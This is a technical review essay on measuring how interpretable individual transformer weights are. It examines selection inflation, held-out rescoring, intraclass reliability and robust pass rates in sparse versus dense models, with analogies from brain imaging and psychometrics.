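### What a billion tokens could settle

Turner and colleagues estimated the effectiveness of every virtual weight from about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness took too much computation to measure for all of them, so they measured it for a random sample of 7,765, each over a billion tokens, with a 95% confidence interval. In this sample, 47.6% of the weights had positive average helpfulness, 12.7% were dead, and about 40% had negative average helpfulness. Removing a weight could never improve the predictions on average if the model's probabilities were exactly right, but training adjusts only 2.9 million numbers, so it can't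 set 331 million connections separately.

Even with this much text, some confidence intervals included zero, so the signs of those weights' effects remained unsettled. Turner and colleagues also split the text into batches of 16,384 tokens. A single batch would often give ΔCE the wrong sign, so a weight could easily appear to help or to hurt even if its average ΔCE over the billion tokens was clearly positive.

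Turner and colleagues still class "tens of percent" of the sample as helpful when they count only the weights whose intervals lie wholly above zero. Chance can't account for that many, because only about 2.5% of the weights, or 194, would have such an interval by luck if none had any average effect.

An effect can have a clear sign and still be too small to matter. An appendix therefore defines a region of practical equivalence, a band around zero in which effects count as negligible. A weight counts as positive only if its whole interval lies above the band, and as practically zero only if its whole interval lies inside it. If the interval crosses an edge of the band, the weight is uncertain. To choose the width, Turner and colleagues started with the trained model's improvement of 4.94 nats per token, on test data, over giving every token equal probability. Divided equally among 331 million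 virtual weights, this is about 15 billionths of a nat each.

The same gain divided equally among the 2.9 million stored parameters is 1.7 millionths of a nat each, only just above the noise floor in Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's study. Real effects vary widely and need not sum to the total gain, so this average is only a guide to scale. But it suggests that even in a tiny network, a typical weight's effect could be almost too small to measure, and larger networks divide the gain among many more weights.

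The effects in the sample were very uneven. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the virtual weights account for 90% of the helpful weights' total effect, and 13.6% account for 99%. Harmful weights were nearly as common as helpful ones, but their total effect was about a thirteenth as large.

A second sample, of 1,111 weights, covered the extremes of effectiveness more fully. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. In the middle of the range, effectiveness did not distinguish helpful weights from harmful ones. At the top, all the weights were helpful, and in each family of connections the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. A strong effect is therefore good evidence of a useful role only near the top of the range.

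### Testing the ranking on new text

Turner and colleagues used fresh data for one test. They held out a tenth of their corpus from both training and scoring, removed virtual weights in order from least to most effective, and measured the pruned model's loss on the held-out text.

| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss on held-out text (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 0.0107 |
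| 85% | 0.0702 |

Removing the smallest weights first, whatever their effect, did much worse at every level of pruning. The ranking by effectiveness therefore carries over to new text from the same corpus, at least for large groups of weights. The values for individual weights may still not repeat, because their errors can cancel when tens of millions of weights are removed at once. Turner and colleagues do not report remeasuring single weights on the held-out text.

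That omission matters less for Turner and colleagues than it would for Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim. The model learned from only about 98 million tokens, so unless the 537 million used to measure effectiveness include repeats, more than four-fifths of them were new to it. Its loss was almost the same on training text (about 3.33) as on test text (3.38), so familiar text is unlikely to make weights look much more useful than they are. No language model wrote an explanation from the text, and no program chose the best of a hundred, so the confidence intervals are a fair guide to how much an average might change on another billion tokens. The intervals apply to the size and sign of a weight's effect. Turner and colleagues judged what the weights mean by reading them, without scoring any written descriptions.

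## Why scores fall on the first fresh text

When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim rescored their predicates on text that hadn't been used to produce them, the pass rate fell in all four models. Random measurement error can't explain the drop by itself, because it should raise scores about as often as it lowers them. The main suspected cause is that the program chose whichever of up to 100 predicates scored best on the original text.

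### The best of a hundred

Suppose a weight has 100 candidate predicates, each with a true score of 0.6, meaning the score it would get on an unlimited amount of text. On a limited sample, each candidate's score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.15. A single candidate then reaches the pass mark of 0.75 about 16% of the time. But if the errors are independent, the highest of the 100 scores averages 0.98, so the weight passes almost every time even though every predicate's true score is below the pass mark.

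The excess is selection inflation. If the errors follow a normal distribution, its size depends only on their standard deviation and on N, the number of candidates. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that compares ways of computing this quantity, includes a formula that gives these values:

| Number of candidates (N) | Expected excess of the best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
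| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 150 | 2.65 |

Real candidates for a weight don't have independent errors, because they share the same text and the same ablation effect, and many of them will be true at nearly the same positions. If all pairs of candidates have the same correlation ρ, we can split each error into a shared part and a part of its own, as *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments* (2026) does for a different purpose:

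Xᵢ = √ρ × Z₀ + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ

Z₀ is the same for every candidate, so it raises or lowers all the scores together and has no influence on which one wins. It also averages zero. Only the separate parts Zᵢ produce inflation, which gives:

selection inflation = σ × √(1 − ρ) × m

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single score's error and m is the value from the table. *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) gives the general rule for deriving such results from the independent case. For 100 candidates, the inflation is 1.77σ at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.79σ at a correlation of 0.9. The inflation disappears only when all the errors are identical, for example because the language model wrote the same predicate 100 times.

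Correlation between the candidates' scores can't make the highest score too low on average. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) treats a closely related case, in which someone compares several machine learning models on one shared validation set and picks the best. If the error in each model's measured score averages zero, the winner's measured score is, on average, at least as high as its true score.

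Weights with an ablation effect near zero can have extreme scores, so a normal distribution is a poor assumption for them. The best of 100 such scores could exceed its true value by much more than the table shows.

Candidates also differ in quality, which reduces the inflation. In decision analysis the same effect goes by the name of the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give simulated results for a choice between three options whose estimates have independent errors. When the options are equally good, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations, as in the table above. When their true values are one standard deviation apart, the excess is 0.54, and the best option wins 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the excess is only 0.07, and the best option wins 98% of the time. (The correction was necessary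 because an error in the original simulation had made the excess look much too small, 0.22 instead of 0.54 in the middle case.)

Inflation should therefore be smallest for a weight with one clearly correct description, such as the "import" and "from" weight, because that description beats the others on almost any text. It should be largest for a weight with many mediocre descriptions that are about equally good. If dense models contain more weights with many mediocre descriptions, their scores should fall more on fresh text.

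### The same error in brain imaging

Neuroscientists argued publicly about this problem in 2009. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) called it double dipping, which means using the same data to select something and then to measure it. They examined all 134 functional brain imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, and found at least one such analysis in 57 (42%). They did not conclude that the main claims of those papers were wrong, since the distortion might be small or might not affect the central result.

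To show how large the bias can be, they analysed brain recordings of people looking at pictures of objects and judging either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all of the recordings to select the voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) that responded differently between conditions, then trained a classifier on half of the recordings and tested it on the other half. The classifier identified both the task and the category of object more than 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It did equally well when they replaced the brain data with random numbers.

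The voxel selection had already used the classifier's test half, so the test data were not fresh. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues kept the selection separate from the test, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the brain data, accuracy also fell to chance for the task, but only to about 75% for the object category. The original figures had been equally impressive for a real effect, a false one and pure noise, and the researchers could distinguish them only by testing on independent data.

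Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, found a related problem by asking how high a correlation between brain activity and personality could be. Noise in either measurement lowers the correlation we observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Vul and colleagues considered reliabilities of about 0.8 realistic for personality scales and 0.7 for brain imaging. At those levels, even a perfect relationship should produce a correlation of only about 0.74, but many published correlations were higher. They wrote to the researchers behind 55 articles and got answers about 53. In 28 of those, the researchers had selected voxels for their correlation with the personality measure and then reported that same correlation.

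Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but attributed this mostly to small samples combined with strict thresholds. His argument matters for weights too, because selection inflation is proportional to σ, which falls with the square root of the amount of text, so four times as much text would halve the inflation. The same search over 100 predicates can be almost harmless for a weight with a precise score and badly misleading for one with a noisy score.

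Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's in-sample score is circular in exactly this sense, and their held-out score is the remedy that Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommended.

### Twelve slices

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim divided each corpus into 12 non-overlapping slices. They used one slice to write and choose the predicates, another for the first held-out score, and the remaining ten for repeated scoring. The chosen predicate stays fixed after the first slice, so nobody can revise it to fit the new text. Re-scoring also takes much less compute than the original search, with four runs of the model per weight on each slice.

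The first re-scoring gave these results:

| Model | In-sample pass rate | Held-out pass rate | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 2.0 | 5% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 4.2 | 20% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 4.2 | 32% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 7.0 | 58% |

The held-out figures match the main results in *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the conference abstract of an earlier version of the study. The abstract gave 17–35% for the sparse models and 5–9% for the dense ones.

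The two story models lost the same number of percentage points, but this was a larger share of the dense model's smaller total. The relative fall is more useful for judging how far to trust a pass, because it gives the minimum share of passes that failed to repeat. In Pythia, 12.0% of weights passed in-sample and 5.0% passed on the held-out slice. Some of that 5.0% may have failed in-sample, so at most 5.0% of the weights passed both times, and at least 58% of the original passes failed the second time.

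### Why a pooled rate can fall at all

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim attribute the larger falls in the dense models to regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be closer to the average when repeated. They think predicates that scored well by luck will fall on new text toward the random-predicate average of at most about 0.5. They expect larger falls in dense models because these have more weights with scores near 0.5 and fewer near 1.

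This account is missing a step. If the predicate for each weight had been fixed before anyone looked at either slice, the weight's scores on the two slices would be draws from the same distribution, and it would have the same chance of passing on each. The expected pass rate over all the weights would therefore be the same for both slices, whatever the distribution of true scores and however noisy the measurements.

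Individual weights would still regress to the mean. Those that passed the first time would score lower on average the second time, and some would fail, but about as many others would rise above the threshold. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example in which researchers measure the firing of biological neurons before and after a manipulation. The population as a whole doesn't change, but if the researchers group the neurons by their first measurement, firing seems to increase in those that started low. Regression to the mean can therefore explain why particular weights stop passing, but not why fewer pass in total.

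The most obvious explanation for the fall in the total is that the predicates were produced from the first slice. Selecting among the candidates on that slice gives the first score an advantage that does not carry over to the next. The predicates can also overfit the snippets they were written from. If a weight matters at proper names and the snippets happen to contain "Tom" and "Lily", the language model may write a predicate that lists only those two names, which will miss other names in the next slice. This could happen even if the language model wrote only one candidate.

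Overfitting and selection inflation are hard to separate here because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim wrote the predicates and chose among them on the same slice. Separating the two would take three slices, one for writing the predicates, one for choosing among them and one for measuring the winner. Each candidate's drop in score from the first slice to the second would show the overfitting, and the winner's drop from the second to the third would show the selection inflation.

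The slices could also differ by chance, for example if the held-out slice of a Python corpus contained more unusual programs. Such a difference could raise the pass rate as easily as lower it, so chance is a less likely explanation when all four rates fell. However, the two story models share a corpus, so they aren't fully separate cases.

### Two invented models

Once selection has inflated the scores, the distribution of true scores matters, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest. The pass rate falls mainly because of weights whose true scores are a little below the threshold. A weight whose score drops from 0.5 to 0.4 doesn't change the pass rate, because it had already failed. A weight with a true score of 0.6 that selection inflates to 0.8 passes in-sample and will probably fail on the next slice.

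Take two invented models, S and D. In S, 20% of the weights have a true score of 0.95 and the other 80% have a true score of 0.2. In D, 3% are at 0.95, 20% are at 0.6 and 77% are at 0.2. Every measured score has a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.15, and selection adds 0.2 to every in-sample score. With 100 candidates, that much inflation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.72 between their errors. The chances of passing are then the same in both models for weights with the same true score:

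| True score | Share of S | Share of D | Chance of passing in-sample | Chance of passing held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20% | 3% | 99.6% | 90.9% |
| 0.6 | none | 20% | 63.1% | 15.9% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 77% | 1.0% | 0.01% |

The pass rate falls from 20.7% to 18.2% in S, a relative fall of 12%, and from 16.4% to 5.9% in D, a relative fall of 64%. The noise and the inflation are the same in both models, so the whole difference comes from the true scores. About nine-tenths of D's loss comes from the weights at 0.6.

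If we remove the inflation but keep the noise, D's pass rate is 5.9% on both slices, but only about half of the weights that pass on one slice also pass on the other. In S, about 91% of the weights that pass on one slice also pass on the other.

The held-out rate is an unbiased estimate of how often the chosen predicates pass on a slice of this size, but it doesn't measure how many weights have true scores above the threshold. In D, more than half of the weights that pass on the held-out slice have a true score of 0.6 and passed by luck. Picking out those weights and quoting their held-out scores would be double dipping again. This is a reason to score each weight on further slices, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did with the other ten.

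The example supports their explanation but does not rule out others. Another invented model has no weights at 0.6. Instead, 6.6% of its weights are at 0.95 and the rest are at 0.2, but the noise and the inflation are both 40% larger than in S and D. Its pass rate falls from 15.8% to 5.9%, almost exactly as in D. We therefore can't tell from two pass rates whether a model has many weights just below the threshold or has noisier scores.

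The dense models' scores could plausibly be noisier, since very few of their weights have large ablation effects. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim attribute most of the difference to the distribution of scores and little to differences in noise. The first re-scoring can't settle this because it gives only one held-out score per weight, which doesn't show how much a weight's score varies between fresh slices.

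### The slope of held-out on in-sample scores

Pass rates count a weight's drop from 0.76 to 0.74 the same as a drop from 1 to 0. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore also fitted a straight line for each model, predicting a weight's held-out score from its in-sample score. They read a slope of 1 as perfect tracking and a slope of 0 as no predictive value. The slopes follow the same order as the pass rates, with the sparse models above the dense ones.

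A slope below 1 doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong with the predicates. If a measured score is a true score T plus an independent error e, and the two slices are equally noisy, the expected slope is:

slope = variance of T / (variance of T + variance of e)

Error in the in-sample score spreads the weights out along the horizontal axis without changing their held-out scores, which flattens the line. Vul and colleagues' formula describes a closely related effect. If the true scores on the two slices are identical and the two measurements have the same reliability, the observed correlation and the slope both equal that reliability.

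In model S, the variance of the true scores is 0.09 and the variance of the error is 0.0225, so the slope is 0.80. Model D has the same error variance, but the variance of its true scores is only 0.038, so its slope is lower, at 0.63. A difference in slope between a sparse and a dense model therefore isn't enough to conclude that the dense model's scores are noisier or its predicates more overfitted.

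The slope also doesn't reflect selection inflation that is the same for every weight. Adding 0.2 to every in-sample score moves the line sideways without tilting it. Without noise, the slope would be exactly 1 even though every score fell by 0.2 on fresh text. In practice, inflation probably differs between weights, and those differences do affect the slope.

Extreme scores can also distort a least-squares line, because points far from the average influence it strongly. For example, a weight with an ablation effect near zero might score 8 in-sample and 0.3 held-out. A few such weights could flatten the line for a whole model, even if most of its other scores barely moved. A rank correlation would be less sensitive to them.

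### How much depends on the settings

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether their results depend on the number of candidates, N, by repeating the procedure with 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 100 and 150. In the sparse models, pass rates rose with N and levelled off at around N = 100, while in the dense models they stayed low. The four models ranked in the same order at every N. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim chose 100 as the default because further candidates added little and the cost of the language model grows in proportion to N.

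There are two reasons why the pass rate might rise with N. A longer search may find better predicates, which is a real gain, or it may simply produce more inflation. Inflation also levels off, since going from 1 candidate to 10 adds 1.54 standard deviations and going from 100 to 150 adds only 0.14. In model D, if all the candidates for a weight were equally good, the in-sample pass rate would be:

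| Candidates | In-sample pass rate in D | Held-out pass rate in D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 11.7% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 16.4% | 5.9% |
| 150 | 17.1% | 5.9% |

A curve that flattens near 100 candidates therefore does not by itself show that the search has found the best available predicates. Comparing in-sample and held-out rates at each N would show how much of the rise is real. Most of the rise is probably real in the sparse Python model, because only 2.0 of its 37.3 percentage points disappeared on the held-out slice at the default of 100 candidates.

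The choice of language model strongly affects the pass rates. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ran the procedure on the same weights with Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o. At the threshold of 0.75, pass rates were higher with stronger language models and differed by up to about 30 percentage points. The held-out rates of the sparse Python model and Pythia-70m differ by about as much. The scored models still ranked in the same order with all four language models.

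A pass rate thus depends partly on the language model that wrote the predicates. A rate of 35% from one study and 20% from another are hardly comparable unless both used the same explainer and the same number of candidates. A stronger explainer may raise the rate by recognising patterns that a weaker one misses, or by fitting its code more closely to the snippets it has seen. Held-out scores can also distinguish these two causes, since only gains from the first should hold up on fresh text.

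The threshold of 0.75 is also a choice. Raising it can only lower a pass rate, and the models ranked in the same order at every threshold Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried, but the size of the differences between models can depend on the threshold. At 0.75, the invented models S and D have held-out pass rates of 18.2% and 5.9%. At 0.5, the rates are 21.8% and 19.7%, because most of D's weights at 0.6 now pass, and S's lead shrinks from about 12 percentage points to 2.

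## What ten re-scorings show

A weight that scores 0.80 on one held-out slice may have a predicate that would score about 0.80 on almost any text, or it may have a mediocre predicate and a lucky slice. Comparing it with the model's other weights doesn't help, because scores on one slice vary with both lasting differences between weights and luck, and their spread doesn't separate the two. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore scored each chosen predicate on ten further slices.

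Only lasting differences between weights repeat from slice to slice, so in a model with hundreds of scored weights, even two fresh slices would give a fair estimate of how much of the spread is lasting. The in-sample slice can't be one of the two, because the program used it to choose the predicates. With ten slices, we can also judge individual weights.

### Splitting the spread

Medical researchers face the same problem when they measure each patient's blood pressure several times. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat each measurement as a sum of three parts. For weights and slices, the sum is:

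score of weight i on slice j = μ + rᵢ + vᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average over all weights, rᵢ is the lasting difference between weight i and that average, and vᵢⱼ is the error on slice j. If σᵣ² is the variance of the lasting differences and σᵥ² is the variance of the errors, then:

reliability = σᵣ² / (σᵣ² + σᵥ²)

Statisticians call this ratio the intraclass correlation. It is 1 if every weight gets the same score on every slice, and 0 if the weights differ only by luck. An invented example with three weights and four slices shows how to estimate it:

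| Weight | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Slice 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

On slice 1, A and B have the same score and both pass. A also passes on every other slice, but B passes on none of them.

The squared deviations of the scores from their own weight's average sum to 0.04 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.04 for C, or 0.18 in total. Dividing this by 9 (three for each weight, one fewer than the number of slices) gives the mean square within weights, MSW = 0.02, which estimates the error variance σᵥ².

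The three averages have a variance of 0.09. Multiplying by the number of slices gives the mean square between weights, MSB = 0.36. This estimates 4σᵣ² + σᵥ² rather than 4σᵣ², because some luck remains in an average of four scores. The lasting variance is therefore about (0.36 − 0.02)/4 = 0.085, and the reliability is 0.085/0.105, or 0.81. For k slices, the general formula is:

reliability = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW)

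An average over several slices is more reliable than a single score, because averaging divides the error variance by the number of slices. In the example, the reliability of the four-slice average is 0.085/(0.085 + 0.005), or 0.94.

The estimate is sensitive to extreme scores. If C had scored 8 on slice 4 instead of 0.4, the estimate would fall from 0.81 to −0.12, which in practice means zero, even though A and B would be as stable as before. A weight with almost no ablation effect might produce a score that extreme.

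One slice can also be easier or harder than the others. Liljequist and colleagues distinguish absolute agreement, a version of the ratio that counts such shifts as error, from consistency, which ignores them. Absolute agreement suits this study better because the pass mark is fixed at 0.75, so a slice that lowers every score by 0.1 makes some weights fail. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim don't specify which version they used.

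### Reliability in the real models

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report a reliability of around 85–90% for the two sparse models and 47% for Pythia-70m. They give no number in the text for the dense story model. According to Liljequist and colleagues, researchers often regard values above 80% or 90% as good or excellent, while a value below 50% means more unwanted variance than variance of interest. They add that the value needed depends on what the measurement is for.

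The sparse models contain many weights with tiny effects, whose scores could be extreme enough to ruin the estimate. A reliability of 85–90% suggests that few scores were that extreme or that the researchers capped or dropped them, but the paper doesn't mention any capping or dropping.

It is also unclear whether the percentages apply to a score from one slice or to an average over ten. If a single score has a reliability of 47%, the ten-slice average has a reliability of 90%. If the average is the one at 47%, a single score has a reliability of only 8%. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe the measure as the share of the spread that remains when new text is drawn, which fits a single slice better, so the calculations below use that reading.

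They conclude that in Pythia, the choice of slice determines most of what looks interpretable. The reliability figure doesn't establish this, because it covers all the weights, and the great majority of Pythia's weights fail on any slice. If many of their scores moved between 0.1 and 0.3 from one slice to the next, reliability would fall even though no weight switched between passing and failing.

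### Why low reliability need not mean noisy weights

Psychologists know this problem from tests that give very consistent results for groups but inconsistent ones for individuals. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. They are slower when the word names a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) notes that every attempt to reproduce this effect in one large project succeeded. Yet the task often doesn't rank people consistently by how much the mismatch slows them down.

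Both results can be true if the effect is about equally large in everyone. People then differ so little that even a small measurement error changes their ranking. Hedge and colleagues point out that if two measures have the same error, the one on which people differ less has lower reliability.

*Reliability and statistical power* (Krajcsi, 2026) separates absolute reliability, the amount of error in a measurement, from relative reliability, which compares that error with the differences between people. In its example, a test can have lower relative reliability for university students than for a more varied group of the same age, because the students are more alike. This restricted-range problem also applies to the reliability of weights, which is a relative measure too.

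The invented models S and D have equally noisy scores, but their reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.63, the same as their slopes. Removing the 3% of D's weights that have a true score of 0.95 lowers its reliability to 0.54, although the remaining weights are no noisier. A model in which every weight had a true score of 0.95 would have a reliability of zero, even though nearly all its weights would pass on any slice.

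The reported figures allow a rough estimate of what it would take to explain the gap in reliability between Pythia and the sparse models. If all the models had equally noisy scores, the lasting differences between weights would have to be about 2.5 to 3.2 times as large in the sparse models as in Pythia. If the lasting differences were equally large, Pythia's errors would have to be larger by the same factor, and six to ten times as much text in each slice would make its scores as reliable as those of the sparse models.

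Both causes are plausible. Pythia has fewer high scores, which narrows the range, and its weights have smaller effects, which makes their scores noisier. A typical standard error for each model would help tell the two causes apart. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim plot the standard errors of their weights but don't summarise them in the text.

A single percentage also hides differences within a model. *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* lists the formula's assumptions, including that all the errors come from the same distribution. This assumption is false for weights, because those with small ablation effects have much noisier scores. Suppose the lasting differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 throughout a model, but the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 for half of its weights and 0.35 for the other half. The reliability is then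 97% in the precise half, 42% in the noisy half and 59% overall.

### The robust rate

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count interpretable weights using the robust rate, which is the share of weights whose average score over the ten slices is at least 0.75 and clearly above a baseline of no interpretability. The last column below shows the robust rate divided by the pass rate on one held-out slice.

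| Model | Pass rate on one held-out slice | Robust rate | Robust rate as a share of the single-slice rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python model | 35.3% | 15.0% | 42% |
| Sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% | 56% |
| Dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% | 17% |
| Pythia-70m | 5.0% | 0.4% | 8% |

If both rates came from the same weights, the last column would be an upper limit on the share of single-slice passes that the robust test confirms, because some robust weights may have failed on that one slice. At least 92% of Pythia's single-slice passes would then fail the robust test. This supports the claim about luck in Pythia much better than Pythia's reliability does.

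The sparse models also lose around half of their passes, which is harder to explain because the invented model S gains passes when scores are averaged over ten slices. Its pass rate rises from 18.2% to 20.0%, because weights with a true score of 0.95 that failed on one slice by bad luck pass on the average. In D, the rate falls from 5.9% to 3.0%, because the weights with a true score of 0.6 can no longer pass by luck.

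The reported reliabilities also suggest a much smaller loss for the sparse models. If a model's scores follow a normal distribution, averaging over ten slices multiplies their standard deviation by √(R + (1 − R)/10), where R is the reliability of a single score. Fewer weights then reach a pass mark that is above the model's average score. With R at 85% for the sparse models and 47% for Pythia, the rates would be:

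| Model | One held-out slice | Expected for the ten-slice average | Reported robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python model | 35.3% | 34% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 17.2% | 15% | 9.6% |
| Pythia-70m | 5.0% | 1.1% | 0.4% |

Real scores aren't normally distributed, so these are only rough estimates. Averaging alone could account for most of Pythia's loss but very little of the sparse Python model's. If the published reliabilities apply to the ten-slice average instead, the sparse story model should fall to 7–10%, which fits its robust rate. The sparse Python model should fall only to 28–30%, about twice its reported rate.

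Something else must have removed many of the sparse models' weights, most likely the requirement that the average be clearly above the baseline. A weight with a high average can still fail that requirement if its scores vary too much, and such a failure may mean only that ten slices were too little text.

### Clearly above what?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe the robust test inconsistently. In their methods section, a weight passes if they are confident that its average is above the 0.75 threshold, which suggests that the average must exceed 0.75 by some margin. Elsewhere, the average must be at least 0.75 and more than two standard errors above a "not-interpretable" baseline, but they never give the baseline's value.

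A weight's standard error is the standard deviation of its ten scores divided by √10. The choice of baseline determines how large it can be before the weight fails:

| Baseline | Largest standard error allowed at an average of 0.80 | Largest standard error allowed at an average of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, where the predicate captures none of the effect | 0.40 | 0.475 |
| 0.5, the highest average for a random predicate | 0.15 | 0.225 |
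| 0.75, the pass mark | 0.025 | 0.10 |

Suppose a weight has an average score of 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between slices. The standard error of the average is 0.16, so the weight passes easily against a baseline of 0, narrowly fails against 0.5 and fails by a wide margin against 0.75.

It is slightly unclear what "standard error" means here. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe it as how much a score varies between slices, which is closer to a standard deviation. If they used the standard deviation without dividing by √10, the test is about three times as strict as the table suggests, which could explain much of the loss in the sparse models.

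A fixed baseline is also crude. A random predicate's average score is about equal to its coverage, so a fairer baseline for each weight would be its predicate's coverage, which the program already records.

### How many weights passed by luck

Ten scores give only a rough estimate of a standard error. If the scores are normally distributed, the estimate is typically off by about 24%, and 95% of the time it is between 55% and 145% of the true value. When a weight's ten scores happen to be unusually close together, its score will therefore look more certain than it is.

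To estimate how many weights pass by luck, we need to know how many Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested. Their table of rates doesn't include this, but it does give a standard error for each rate. If they calculated these in the usual way for a percentage p of n weights, then:

n = p × (1 − p) / (standard error)²

For the sparse Python model, the in-sample rate is 37.3% with a standard error of 3.9 percentage points, which implies about 154 weights. The robust rate is 15.0% with a standard error of 1.7 points, which implies about 441. The same calculation gives the following numbers for all four models:

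| Model | In-sample | One held-out slice | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python model | 154 | 150 | 441 |
| Sparse story model | 748 | 727 | 717 |
| Dense story model | 585 | 569 | 410 |
| Pythia-70m | 1,304 | 1,319 | 443 |

Some of these counts are very approximate because the published standard errors are rounded. Pythia's 443, for example, could be anything from about 290 to 720. But rounding can't explain why the sparse Python model has almost three times as many weights in the robust column as in the others, or why Pythia has far fewer. Unless Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim calculated the standard errors differently, the rates for these two models come from different sets of weights, and the shares of 42% and 8% are only rough comparisons. The counts for the sparse story model are almost the same throughout, so a change of sample is less likely to explain why it lost nearly half.

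Pythia's robust rate of 0.4% corresponds to about two weights, and the dense story model's 1.5% to about six. Either rate would change noticeably if a couple of weights crossed the threshold. The rates differ by 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.7, which is too uncertain to show which dense model has the higher robust rate.

Suppose the baseline and every weight's true score are exactly 0.5. If the errors are normal, about 3.8% of the weights will have an average more than two estimated standard errors above the baseline. With the true standard errors, it would be 2.3%. Also requiring an average of at least 0.75 can only reduce the percentage, so 3.8% is an upper bound.

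| Model | Weights tested | Robust weights | False passes in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python model | 441 | 66 | 17 |
| Sparse story model | 717 | 69 | 27 |
| Dense story model | 410 | 6 | 16 |
| Pythia-70m | 443 | 2 | 17 |

Luck could account for every robust weight in the dense models. In the sparse models, even in the worst case, luck can't account for about 49 and 42 of the robust weights (roughly 11% and 6% of those tested). There are probably far fewer false passes than the worst case assumes, because many weights have true scores well below 0.5 and many others have errors too small to raise their scores from 0.5 to 0.75.

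With a baseline of 0, the test protects much less. A weight with a true score of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.25 has about a 16% chance of averaging 0.75 or more. An average that high is nearly always more than two estimated standard errors above zero, so in a model with only such weights, nearly one in six would count as robust. Pythia's rate of 0.4% shows that it has few such weights, but the sparse models' higher rates don't rule them out.

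### An abstract that does not match the table

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report in their abstract that 12 to 31% of weights in sparse models are interpretable. None of the three columns of rates in their main table (in-sample, one held-out slice and robust) contains these figures.

The earlier conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17–35%. This range is easier to trace because it matches the sparse models' pass rates on one held-out slice.

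The later paper also gives a range of "up to 20–30%", but only for sparse-model weights with a large effect on the loss. The corresponding figure for the dense models is 0–3%. The abstract's range of 12 to 31% isn't limited to those weights, and the paper doesn't explain how that range was obtained.

Each end of that range falls between the robust rate and the single-slice rate for one of the sparse models. A moderately strict test would produce such figures, such as one that required a ten-slice average of at least 0.75 and ignored the standard error. The rough calculation above gave 15% and 34% for that test, fairly close to 12% and 31%, but it is only a guess that a test like this was used. For now, it is safer to quote the table and name the test used for each figure. About 10 to 15% of the sparse models' nonzero weights are robustly interpretable, and 17 to 35% pass on a single held-out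 slice.

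## Sparse and dense models compared

On every test that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report, both sparse models do better than both dense ones. They also say that the gap widens once they discard unreliable explanations. But they compare only two models of each kind, and the models differ in much more than how many of their weights are zero.

### Training a model with few weights

Gao and colleagues start from an ordinary dense transformer. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero, leaving the same fraction of nonzero weights in each matrix. This fraction falls steadily to its target over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if it grows into one of the largest in its matrix, because the optimiser still calculates an update for every weight. They also keep at least four nonzero weights for each neuron, so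 that fewer neurons stop working altogether.

In a network of fixed size, removing more weights makes the predictions worse and the circuits for particular tasks smaller. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant makes the predictions better and the circuits smaller.

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues learn an on/off switch for each neuron, each attention channel and each place where a layer reads or writes a channel. They hold each switched-off part at its average activation and look for the smallest set of parts that still performs the task to a chosen standard. They measure the circuit's size by counting the connections between those parts. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with about the same overall loss.

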